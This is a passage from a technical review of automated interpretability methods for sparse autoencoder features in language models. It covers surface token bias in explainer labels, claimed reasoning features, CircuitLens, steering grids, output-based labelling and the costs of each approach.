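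The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is also strict. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning, ignore other text that uses the same phrases, and keep firing when the wording changes. Three failures of each kind are enough to reject a feature, and Gemini could try up to 50 texts of each kind to find them. Many useful labels for ordinary features would probably fail this search. The team measured every activation directly, so the counterexamples don't depend on Gemini's judgment. The verdict does, however, and Gemini also proposed the pattern and wrote the tests. The paper reports no run on features with a well-supported abstract label, such as one for a topic, so it's unclear whether the procedure ever approves a feature. This makes the score of zero out of 248 hard to interpret.

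The descriptions that replaced "reasoning" are more informative than the verdicts for choosing between token labels and abstract labels. In at least six of the 20 cases, Gemini described a common token that activates the feature only inside a certain kind of sentence. For three features the token is "I", and for the others it is "to", words like "the" and "its", or a comma. Neither simple label is right for such a feature, because "reasoning" is too abstract and "the word 'I'" would be surface token bias. Gemini's descriptions also need some correction. It described feature 4010 as detecting the phrase "First, I need to", but "need to" comes after "I" and can't affect the activation there. The activation at "I" must depend on the earlier text, perhaps just "First,", and a sentence such as "First, I laughed" would test this.

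### Why sparsity may favour a stable cue

The paper also offers a mathematical reason to expect such results. SAE training penalises activation, and this is cheap for something that always looks the same but expensive for something that takes many forms. To show this, Ma and colleagues split the activations on reasoning text into two parts:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction v₁ with strength a. The second part, g, represents whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has overall strength b, spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. The SAE is assumed to already have one feature for each direction, so any loss comes from the penalty alone. With penalty λ, the best code reduces every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero.

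Suppose that both parts have a strength of 1 and the penalty takes 0.2 from each feature. The cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64% of its energy (the square of its strength). If the varying part spreads over four directions, each has a typical strength of 0.5, and about half of the energy survives. If it spreads over 100 directions, the typical strength is 0.1, most features fall to zero, and only about 1% survives. The theorem gives the general limit on the surviving energy,

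b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

which shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

The argument assumes that the model has no single direction that is active during reasoning whatever the wording. If it had one, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the cue. Topics also take many forms in text, and SAEs find features for them, presumably because the model computes a shared direction for each topic. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would keep a cue if reasoning has no shared direction, but it can't show that reasoning has none. Ma and colleagues describe their theoretical model as simplified and its value as motivational.

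They also note that their results concern single features chosen by comparing activations, and don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, or take a form that no single feature can capture. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to be tested.

### The case for reasoning features

*I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposing case. They studied a version of Llama 8B trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1, using an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19. They picked ten words that are much more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems, and looked for features that fire around those words. Their measure, ReasonScore, covers two tokens before each word and three after it, and penalises features that respond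 to only a few of the ten. It produced 200 candidates, which they inspected by hand. They kept 46, which they interpreted as uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Their main evidence is that amplifying a feature changed how well the model solved problems. They report results for seven features on three benchmarks, and six of the features raised all three scores. The largest gain was on a set of 30 competition problems, where amplifying one feature raised the number solved from 16 (53.3%) to 20 (66.7%). On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the largest gain was from 93.2% to 95.4%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team had chosen most of the features for their performance on the same 500 problems.

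Ma and colleagues argue that results like these can't establish what a feature represents. Amplifying a detector for "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then recheck its work because that is what usually follows the word. Most of the features did lengthen the model's reasoning, one by up to 20.5%. But the feature behind the largest gain shortened it slightly on all three benchmarks, so extra rechecking is not an obvious explanation for that gain. When Ma and colleagues amplified three of their own candidates in Gemma 3 12B, no score improved, and accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. They used a different model and different features, so this isn't a failed replication. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also reports a gain, of seven percentage points, from features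 selected because they promote keywords for particular reasoning strategies. It uses these features as controls, and they can work as controls even if their labels are wrong.

A second result from Galichin and colleagues is better evidence against the simplest token explanation. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model and ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, reasoning text or both. None of the 46 features had a close match in the first SAE, and only 4% had one after training on reasoning text with the original model. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, the share rose to between 51% and 60%. A plain detector for "perhaps" or "wait" should also appear with the original model, which processes the same tokens. The features may instead depend on how the reasoning model uses these words, which would make "the word 'wait'" a poor label too. The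 result wouldn't establish that "uncertainty" is a good label, since a feature for a stock phrase in the reasoning model's style would show the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues used this SAE and found that inserted tokens raised the activation of 77% of their candidate features with mathematics and 59% with general questions. They chose those candidates by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so the 46 features still lack an insertion test. Galichin and colleagues don't respond to the criticism in the version of their paper published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

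### Pushing explainers towards abstraction

Some prompts already tell explainers to describe ideas and avoid listing tokens, which is a natural remedy for surface token bias. The reasoning features show that this instruction risks hiding a feature's response to particular tokens. An explainer that sees "First, I need to" in twenty passages of problem-solving could easily label the feature "step-by-step reasoning", and nothing in those passages would contradict the label.

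Whether such an instruction helps depends on the layer. In the earlier example, the explainer gave token labels to 90% of token-driven features and, wrongly, to 20% of context-dependent ones. Suppose a new prompt halves both rates, and we count only labels of the wrong type.

| Token-driven features per 100 | Wrong labels, old prompt | Wrong labels, new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 (6 abstract, 8 token) | 37 (33 abstract, 4 token) |
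| 10 | 19 (1 abstract, 18 token) | 14.5 (5.5 abstract, 9 token) |

Surface token bias falls by half in both layers, but total errors in the first layer more than double because the explainer now gives abstract labels to features that only detect tokens. A researcher who only counted token labels before and after the change would see an improvement in both layers. Inserting each feature's top tokens into unrelated text would reveal the new errors.

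## Trials of explainers given different evidence

Asking an explainer for more abstract labels gives it no new facts about the feature. Several research groups have instead changed the evidence, by showing explainers which earlier words influenced a feature or which words it promotes. One group replaced the passages with the feature's own weights. To show that such a change reduces surface token bias, a trial must keep the rest of the pipeline the same and use a score that falls when a label leaves out the context. Hardly any of these trials do both.

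### Showing which earlier words mattered

A standard prompt marks where a feature fires, but the explainer has to guess which other words influenced the activation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed CircuitLens to calculate those influences from the model. They built it for context-dependent features that a list of tokens couldn't describe, and applied it to transcoders for Gemma 2 2B.

Information from earlier tokens reaches the current one through attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies some information from it in proportion. The contribution of an earlier token s to a feature on token t, through one head, is

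(attention weight from t to s) × (what the head copies from s · the feature's input weights)

CircuitLens keeps the tokens with unusually large contributions and hides the rest of the passage. For the "stop" feature, a long sentence should shrink to little more than "don't stop", with "stop" marked. The program then groups passages that have the same contributing heads and earlier features. The explainer labels each group separately and merges the results, so that a feature with several uses isn't described only by its most common one.

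One feature in layer 12 fires on words for various entities, with no clear pattern. The earlier tokens that CircuitLens kept include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. Hiding the other words made less difference for a feature that fires on colour adjectives, often ones describing clothing. An explainer that saw whole passages had already mentioned colours and clothing in its label, perhaps because the garment usually comes right after the colour.

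The trial used a score called clarity, which can detect a bad token label. A language model writes new texts from the label, and clarity measures how much more strongly the feature fires on them than on ordinary text. For a feature that rarely fires, clarity should be close to the share of the new texts that activate it. The label "the word 'stop'" should therefore score poorly if the feature also needs "don't", unless the model writes "don't stop" most of the time. The table compares CircuitLens with labels written from whole passages, both using strongly activating passages from the same 2.3 billion tokens. It also gives purity, which falls when the feature fires on text that doesn't fit the label.

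| Layer | Clarity: whole passages | Clarity: CircuitLens | Purity: whole passages | Purity: CircuitLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 21 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average of all ten layers tested | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

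Clarity improved at every layer, the best result for any change of evidence described here. It is less clear that information about context caused the improvement. Two of the three largest gains came in layers 0 and 4, where many features detect tokens and context should matter least. Layer 12, which has the most context-dependent features, gained only 0.10. At layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, the older labels also scored almost exactly the same as in the team's trial on token-based features. The team may have reused those features at these layers. If so, the results from four of the ten layers provide little evidence about features that depend on context.

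CircuitLens also changed several things at once. It normally samples 100 passages per feature, compared with 15 for the older labels, and it uses a different prompt, which favours literal patterns. The explainer has to treat the snippets as raw strings before it considers their meaning, and if a single token dominates, it should "output that token or structural label exactly". In snippets of the "stop" feature, one token dominates by design, so an explainer could follow this rule and write "stop" even though it can see "don't". The prompt's worked example is less literal, since its label describes "to" in phrases that express purpose. A trial that gave two explainers the same prompt and passages, with the passages masked for only one of them, would isolate the effect of the masking.

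Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran a second version with passages from each feature's whole activation range, taken from a much smaller collection of 24 million tokens. Average clarity fell to 0.40 and purity to 0.44, but because they changed the collection and the sampling together, the lower scores can't be attributed to either change alone. They still think such passages represent a feature more faithfully.

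### Context that no single word carries

CircuitLens keeps only tokens with an unusually large influence. That suits a condition such as "don't", but evidence of a topic or dialect may be spread across dozens of words that each have a small influence. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights of GPT-2 Small to find this kind of context in the model's first layer.

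Some attention heads in that layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text and pay little regard to what the words are. An attention weight is hard to calculate in isolation, because the weights have to add up to one and each therefore depends on every other token. Gibson showed that for these heads the total used in this adjustment stays fairly stable from text to text. He could therefore estimate it once, from a single "calibration text", and treat it as a constant. With six such heads combined, the effect of the preceding text on neuron j becomes a simple sum,

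Σᵢ posᵢ · contribution(j, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token at position i, posᵢ is a weight that depends on how far back it is, and the contribution is a fixed number for each pair of neuron and token. The first step of this approximation, which separates position from content, typically misplaces about 5% of a head's attention.

Gibson then fixed the current token at "the" and looked for neurons to which many vocabulary items make a large contribution. Because the current token never changed, those contributions had to come from the context. This is the same as comparing two sentences that share a current token but differ in context, except that it covers the whole vocabulary and needs no test sentences. He found hundreds of these neurons in a layer best known for neurons that detect single words.

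Tokens that increase neuron 704's activation include "UK", "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and tokens that decrease it include "mom", "color", "Center" and "Texas". Gibson describes the neuron as distinguishing Commonwealth from American English. An explainer that saw only "the" in brackets would have little chance of finding this distinction, particularly from a 32-token passage, which might contain no distinctive spelling.

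Gibson's description is an interpretation of a word list. The list also includes "London", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", so the neuron may respond partly to places as well as to spelling. Testing it on an American newspaper's article about London would help separate the two. Gibson also used the same current token throughout, so it is unclear whether these neurons respond to the context alone or to particular words in that context. He wasn't testing explainers and didn't compare his descriptions with automatic labels. His method could provide evidence to an explainer, but only for a model's first layer, because the inputs to attention heads in later layers are no longer plain tokens.

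### Describing a feature by its effect

Other changes concern the text after the firing token. Shu and colleagues divide methods for explaining SAE features into input-based and output-based methods. Output-based methods seem well suited to features whose firing tokens have nothing in common. In Parkhamchuk and Payne's audit, seven of 50 labels (14%) described a feature's input when describing its effect would have been better.

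Liu and Deng used vocabulary projection, a calculation with the unembedding matrix, to find the tokens a feature promotes. Of the ways to find a feature's effect on the model's output, this one needs the least computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of evidence with passages that activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that descriptions improved when they covered both what activates a feature and what it promotes.

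Golimblevskaia and colleagues' own results are less favourable. When they added promoted tokens to their lists of activating tokens, average clarity fell from 0.63 to 0.56, and it fell at all ten layers. Clarity would be expected to fall even if every added token were correct, because it measures whether text written from the label makes the feature fire, and a feature that promotes "knee" needn't fire on "knee". Faithfulness, their measure of effects, should have risen, but it averaged 0.04 with or without the promoted tokens. The team attributes these low values to the transcoders, where changing one feature seldom has much effect on the model's output.

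CircuitLens takes output evidence from actual text. It lets the model write up to 15 tokens after the firing token and calculates how much the feature contributed to each. One layer-21 feature fires on "on" and certain verbs, and contributes to phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". Another often fires on "and", "our", "in" and "the" in anatomical text. A token label would list these function words, but in these passages the feature consistently contributes to names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model writes "knee". The contributions show this even when the passage hasn't mentioned a body part yet. Adding this output evidence raised average clarity over the ten layers only from 0.60 to 0.62, but clarity tests the input side, so the small gain is again weak evidence about the method.

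Output evidence can also lead to a new mistake. Golimblevskaia and colleagues wrote a prompt for combining activating and promoted tokens. Its worked example has "on" as an activating token and "behalf" as a promoted one, and the sample answer is the token "on" in the context of "on behalf of". But "behalf" comes after "on", so it can't affect whether the feature fires there. This label implies that the feature doesn't fire on "on the table", but the evidence in the example is also consistent with a feature that fires on every "on" and makes "behalf" a little more likely each time. The label "Fires on 'on', promotes 'behalf'" would state the two claims separately.

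### Steering at more than one strength

Researchers can also find out what a feature does by steering, or adding the feature's output direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that the usual check of steering one feature at one strength can confirm a label that other strengths would contradict.

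Their main example is a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", after openings such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". They asked the model eight questions about its identity, 12 times each, at five strengths. A negative strength suppresses the feature and a positive one amplifies it.

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
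| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature removes the disclaimers, as expected from its label, but amplifying it unexpectedly removes them too. At +500, the model instead writes about being "deep in contemplation and introspection". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an "activation regime", the form the feature takes in ordinary text, rather than the direction's effects over its whole range.

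The Qwen result is weaker than it appears in the table, because steering at +500 mostly damaged the text. Only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The usual detectors for broken text, which look for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the damaged answers, so the researchers had to add a measure of vocabulary diversity to detect the problem. The feature also failed their preset criterion for a switch from one coherent style to another. When they screened all 50 top-ranked Qwen features, they found no further coherent switch.

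In the second case, from Gemma 2 2B, the text is fluent. Suppressing the feature at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. However, suppressing a disclaimer feature ought to reduce disclaimers, so this test does not refute the label "AI self-disclaimer". The "we" voice may be a second meaning of the same direction, or it may be how Gemma answers once disclaimers become less likely.

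Neither case bears directly on surface token bias. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen averaged each feature's activation over whole answers and took their labels from the answers with high averages, so their results would look the same whether the feature fired on every "I" or only on "AI". They do show that claims about when a feature fires and claims about its effect need separate tests. They also cite a finding by Arad and colleagues that features which score well on one kind of test seldom score well on the other.

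The effect of a single feature can also be incomplete evidence. When the two researchers suppressed the disclaimer feature together with two others, about philosophy of mind and wonder, 7 of 72 answers, including recipes for tomato soup, filled up with placeholder codes. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at the same strength left the recipes intact. Random directions that disturbed the activations equally produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360. An output label based on one feature at a time would omit the combined effect of the three.

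### A claimed bias towards frequent patterns

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose a different cause in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*. They argue that explanations drawn from activating text favour "linguistic patterns" over topics because such patterns are more frequent, and they call this frequency bias. If they are right, surface token bias would result from the statistics of text, whatever the prompt looks like.

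Their argument uses a simple model of writing, in which each word depends on a topic vector that drifts slowly:

cₙ = cₙ₋₁ + εₙ, and therefore cₙ = c₀ + ε₁ + … + εₙ

Here c₀ is the starting topic and each ε is a small random step. Wu and colleagues take c₀ to represent the topic of the text and the steps to represent its linguistic patterns. A text of N words has one c₀ and N steps, so they conclude that linguistic patterns are N times as common as topics, and that SAE features and their explanations will mostly reflect the patterns.

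This conclusion doesn't follow from the model. The starting topic c₀ is part of every cₙ, so it influences all N words, and an SAE trained on individual tokens is exposed to it N times as well. The steps are also defined as changes of topic, and nothing in the equations makes them grammar or repeated phrases. The conclusion may still be true, since short local patterns are very common in training text, but here it is an assumption. It also mixes a claim about what features learn with a claim about how explainers describe them. If features do learn mostly local patterns, labels that name local patterns are correct.

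The proposed remedy can be judged separately. Wu and colleagues take candidate words from a fixed vocabulary instead of collecting phrases from activating text. They choose the set of M words, V, with the highest mutual information with what the feature encodes, C:

I(V; C) = H(C) − H(C | V)

H(C) is the uncertainty about the feature before one sees the words, and H(C | V) is what remains afterwards. H(C) is the same for every set of words, so the best set leaves the least uncertainty. A word can enter the set only once, however often it occurs in text, so one repeated phrase can't fill the whole explanation. A language model then summarises the words.

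The researchers report that the resulting explanations use more varied words and describe topics more often than those of earlier methods, and that they helped steer a model away from harmful requests. Variety is a poor measure of accuracy, though, because the method produces it by design. For a feature that fires on "Stark" in any context, a varied list of words about authority would score well on variety but be wrong. A set of words also can't express a condition such as "'stop' after 'don't'", because it has no order or grammar. The method seems best suited to topic features, but identifying those features would first require another test.

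### Telling the explainer what kinds of features exist

Most explainer prompts ask for one description and don't specify whether it should cover the feature's input or its output. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote a prompt that distinguishes three kinds of feature in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a model's answer on one prompt. Researchers sort these features into named groups to make the graph readable, which can take a person one to two hours. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort them using automatic labels.

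For each label, GPT-5 mini saw five activating passages, the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study. It had to decide among three types:

- an input feature, which fires on a token or a category of tokens;
- an output feature, labelled "say X", which makes a particular word or kind of word more likely;
- an abstract feature, which depends on the kind of text or situation and often needs "the surrounding context of activations, not just the highlighted token".

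The prompt also has a rule for telling the first two apart. If the marked tokens are content words, the label should be the concept itself. If they are structural words that lead up to something, such as prepositions and articles, the label should be "say" followed by what comes next, provided the passages are consistent. This would help with the anatomical feature above, whose marked words are mostly structural. It would help less with the "stop" feature, because "stop" is a content word and the rule would produce the label "stop". The explainer would have to recognise the feature as abstract to choose a different label.

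In the next step, GPT-5 mini groups the labels and leaves out features for grammar, punctuation and sentence structure unless the prompt is about them. This makes the graph easier to read. It also removes many features that a token label would describe correctly, and any context-dependent features that were mislabeled as grammatical in the first step.

Patel and colleagues compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In the first test, a language model had to pick which of ten labels belonged to a described group. It succeeded 80.8% of the time with automatic groups about the same size as the human ones, and 66.6% with the human groups. In the second test, it had to find the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the group, and it scored about 82% with both kinds of group. The first test compares labels with a description made from labels, so a wrong token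 label can pass if it is consistently wrong. In the second test, the five non-activating passages came from features left out of the groups, and they did not necessarily share a token with the activating ones.

On 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the program found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) in 97 cases. Amplifying that group made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that these groups matter for the answer, but it doesn't test when their features fire. There is also some risk of circularity, because the explainer sees the question while it writes the labels. It is told to use the question only to settle ambiguities, but when a feature is ambiguous, the question could determine whether the label describes a word or an idea. The researchers report no comparison with a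 prompt that lacks the three types, so they haven't shown whether the distinction helps.

### Labels without any passages

If marked passages lead explainers to focus on tokens, one could remove the passages. *SAEVerbalizer* adds a feature's output direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model processes a fixed request for an explanation. The model receives no other information about the feature. Meng, Guo and colleagues trained the layers above this insertion point to produce a label, using 12,000 to 48,000 already labeled features.

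Those training labels came from Neuronpedia, where explainers had written them from strongly activating passages. Before training, the language-model judge described earlier, which gives priority to the marked words, discarded labels that the passages didn't support. The trained model never sees a marked token, but it learns from labels that explainers based on marked tokens and the judge selected partly for fitting them. Any token bias in the labels would probably carry over to the model.

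The main measure, reference agreement, is the share of new features for which the generated label agrees with the one on Neuronpedia. It can't show whether the trained model avoids surface token bias, because a better label may count as a disagreement. This could happen if Neuronpedia has "the word 'stop'" and the trained model writes "'stop' after 'don't'". The researchers also caution that agreement doesn't establish correctness.

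| Gemma 3 model and layer (12,000 training labels) | Agreement on 1,000 new features |
|---|---|
| 1B, layer 7 | 19.6% |
| 1B, layer 22 | 3.9% |
| 4B, layer 9 | 32.9% |
| 27B, layer 16 | 48.1% |
| 27B, layer 53 | 24.5% |

Larger models did much better, but quadrupling the training labels for the best configuration raised agreement only to 52.3%. Agreement also dropped in late layers. One reason may be that fewer layers remain to turn the direction into words. Another may be that the output direction reflects a feature's effect, while the Neuronpedia labels mostly describe its input. Liu and Deng found the input and output sides closely aligned in Gemma 2 but not in the later layers of Llama. For a Llama feature that fires on function words and promotes pronouns, a model that sees only the output direction would have no direct evidence of where the feature fires.

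### Costs and gains

The table compares these trials with Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which tests its own hypotheses on new sentences. Clarity values are averages over ten layers.

| Change to the explainer | Compared with | Result | Would the measure catch a wrong token label? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked and grouped passages (Golimblevskaia and colleagues) | Whole passages | Clarity 0.43 → 0.60 | Yes | 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features |
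| Influenced output tokens added | Masked passages alone | Clarity 0.60 → 0.62 | Yes, but it ignores effects | 4 to 12 further GPU-hours |
| Promoted tokens added to token lists | Token lists alone | Clarity 0.63 → 0.56 | Yes, but it penalises effects | One multiplication per feature |
| Words chosen by mutual information (Wu and colleagues) | Phrases from activating text | More varied words, more topics | No | A search over a vocabulary |
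| Three types of feature (Patel and colleagues) | Human groups | 67% → 81% and 82% → 82% | No | About 0.1 cents per feature |
| Output direction only (*SAEVerbalizer*) | Existing labels | Up to 52% agreement | No | Thousands of labels for training |
| Agent with its own tests | Standard labels | Average score 83.8% → 81.6% | Rarely | $0.39 to $1.70 per feature |

Explaining all 16,384 features of a small Gemma Scope SAE would cost about $3 with the standard pipeline, at about 0.02 cents per feature, and $6,400 to $27,900 with the agent. CircuitLens would take about 130 GPU-hours, plus five to record the activations, not counting the cost of the explainer.

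Of the changes in the table, the agent supplies the most useful evidence, because it alone gives the explainer passages on which the feature is inactive, and these can rule out a token label. Its score fell slightly, but the test was one of the least informative, because it used random passages that seldom contain the token. The trial could be repeated with clarity scores or hard negatives using existing methods.

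### Changing the features instead

Some researchers blame the features for shallow labels. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) criticises SAEs for learning features such as "The" at the start of a sentence instead of meanings. It attributes the problem to SAE training that ignores how language works, rather than to a lack of deeper concepts in language models. Meaning tends to persist over a passage, while grammar changes from word to word. The paper therefore adds a term to the training objective that makes some features vary smoothly over a text.

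A smooth feature would fire on many neighbouring tokens, so an explainer would see long marked stretches with no single word standing out. The explainer would probably name topics more often, but since it would be describing different features, this wouldn't show that it had improved. The "stop" feature couldn't be smooth, because it depends on two adjacent words. An SAE of this kind would have to represent it among the non-smooth features, where surface token bias would persist.

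A new SAE with better features could end up with more wrong token labels if fewer of its features are token-driven, even though it would have fewer token labels overall. The explainer in the earlier examples wrote 8 wrong token labels per 100 features when 60 of the features were token-driven, and 18 when only 10 were. Smooth features might be easier to label, which would lower the explainer's error rate, but a trial would have to measure that rate separately for the old and new features.
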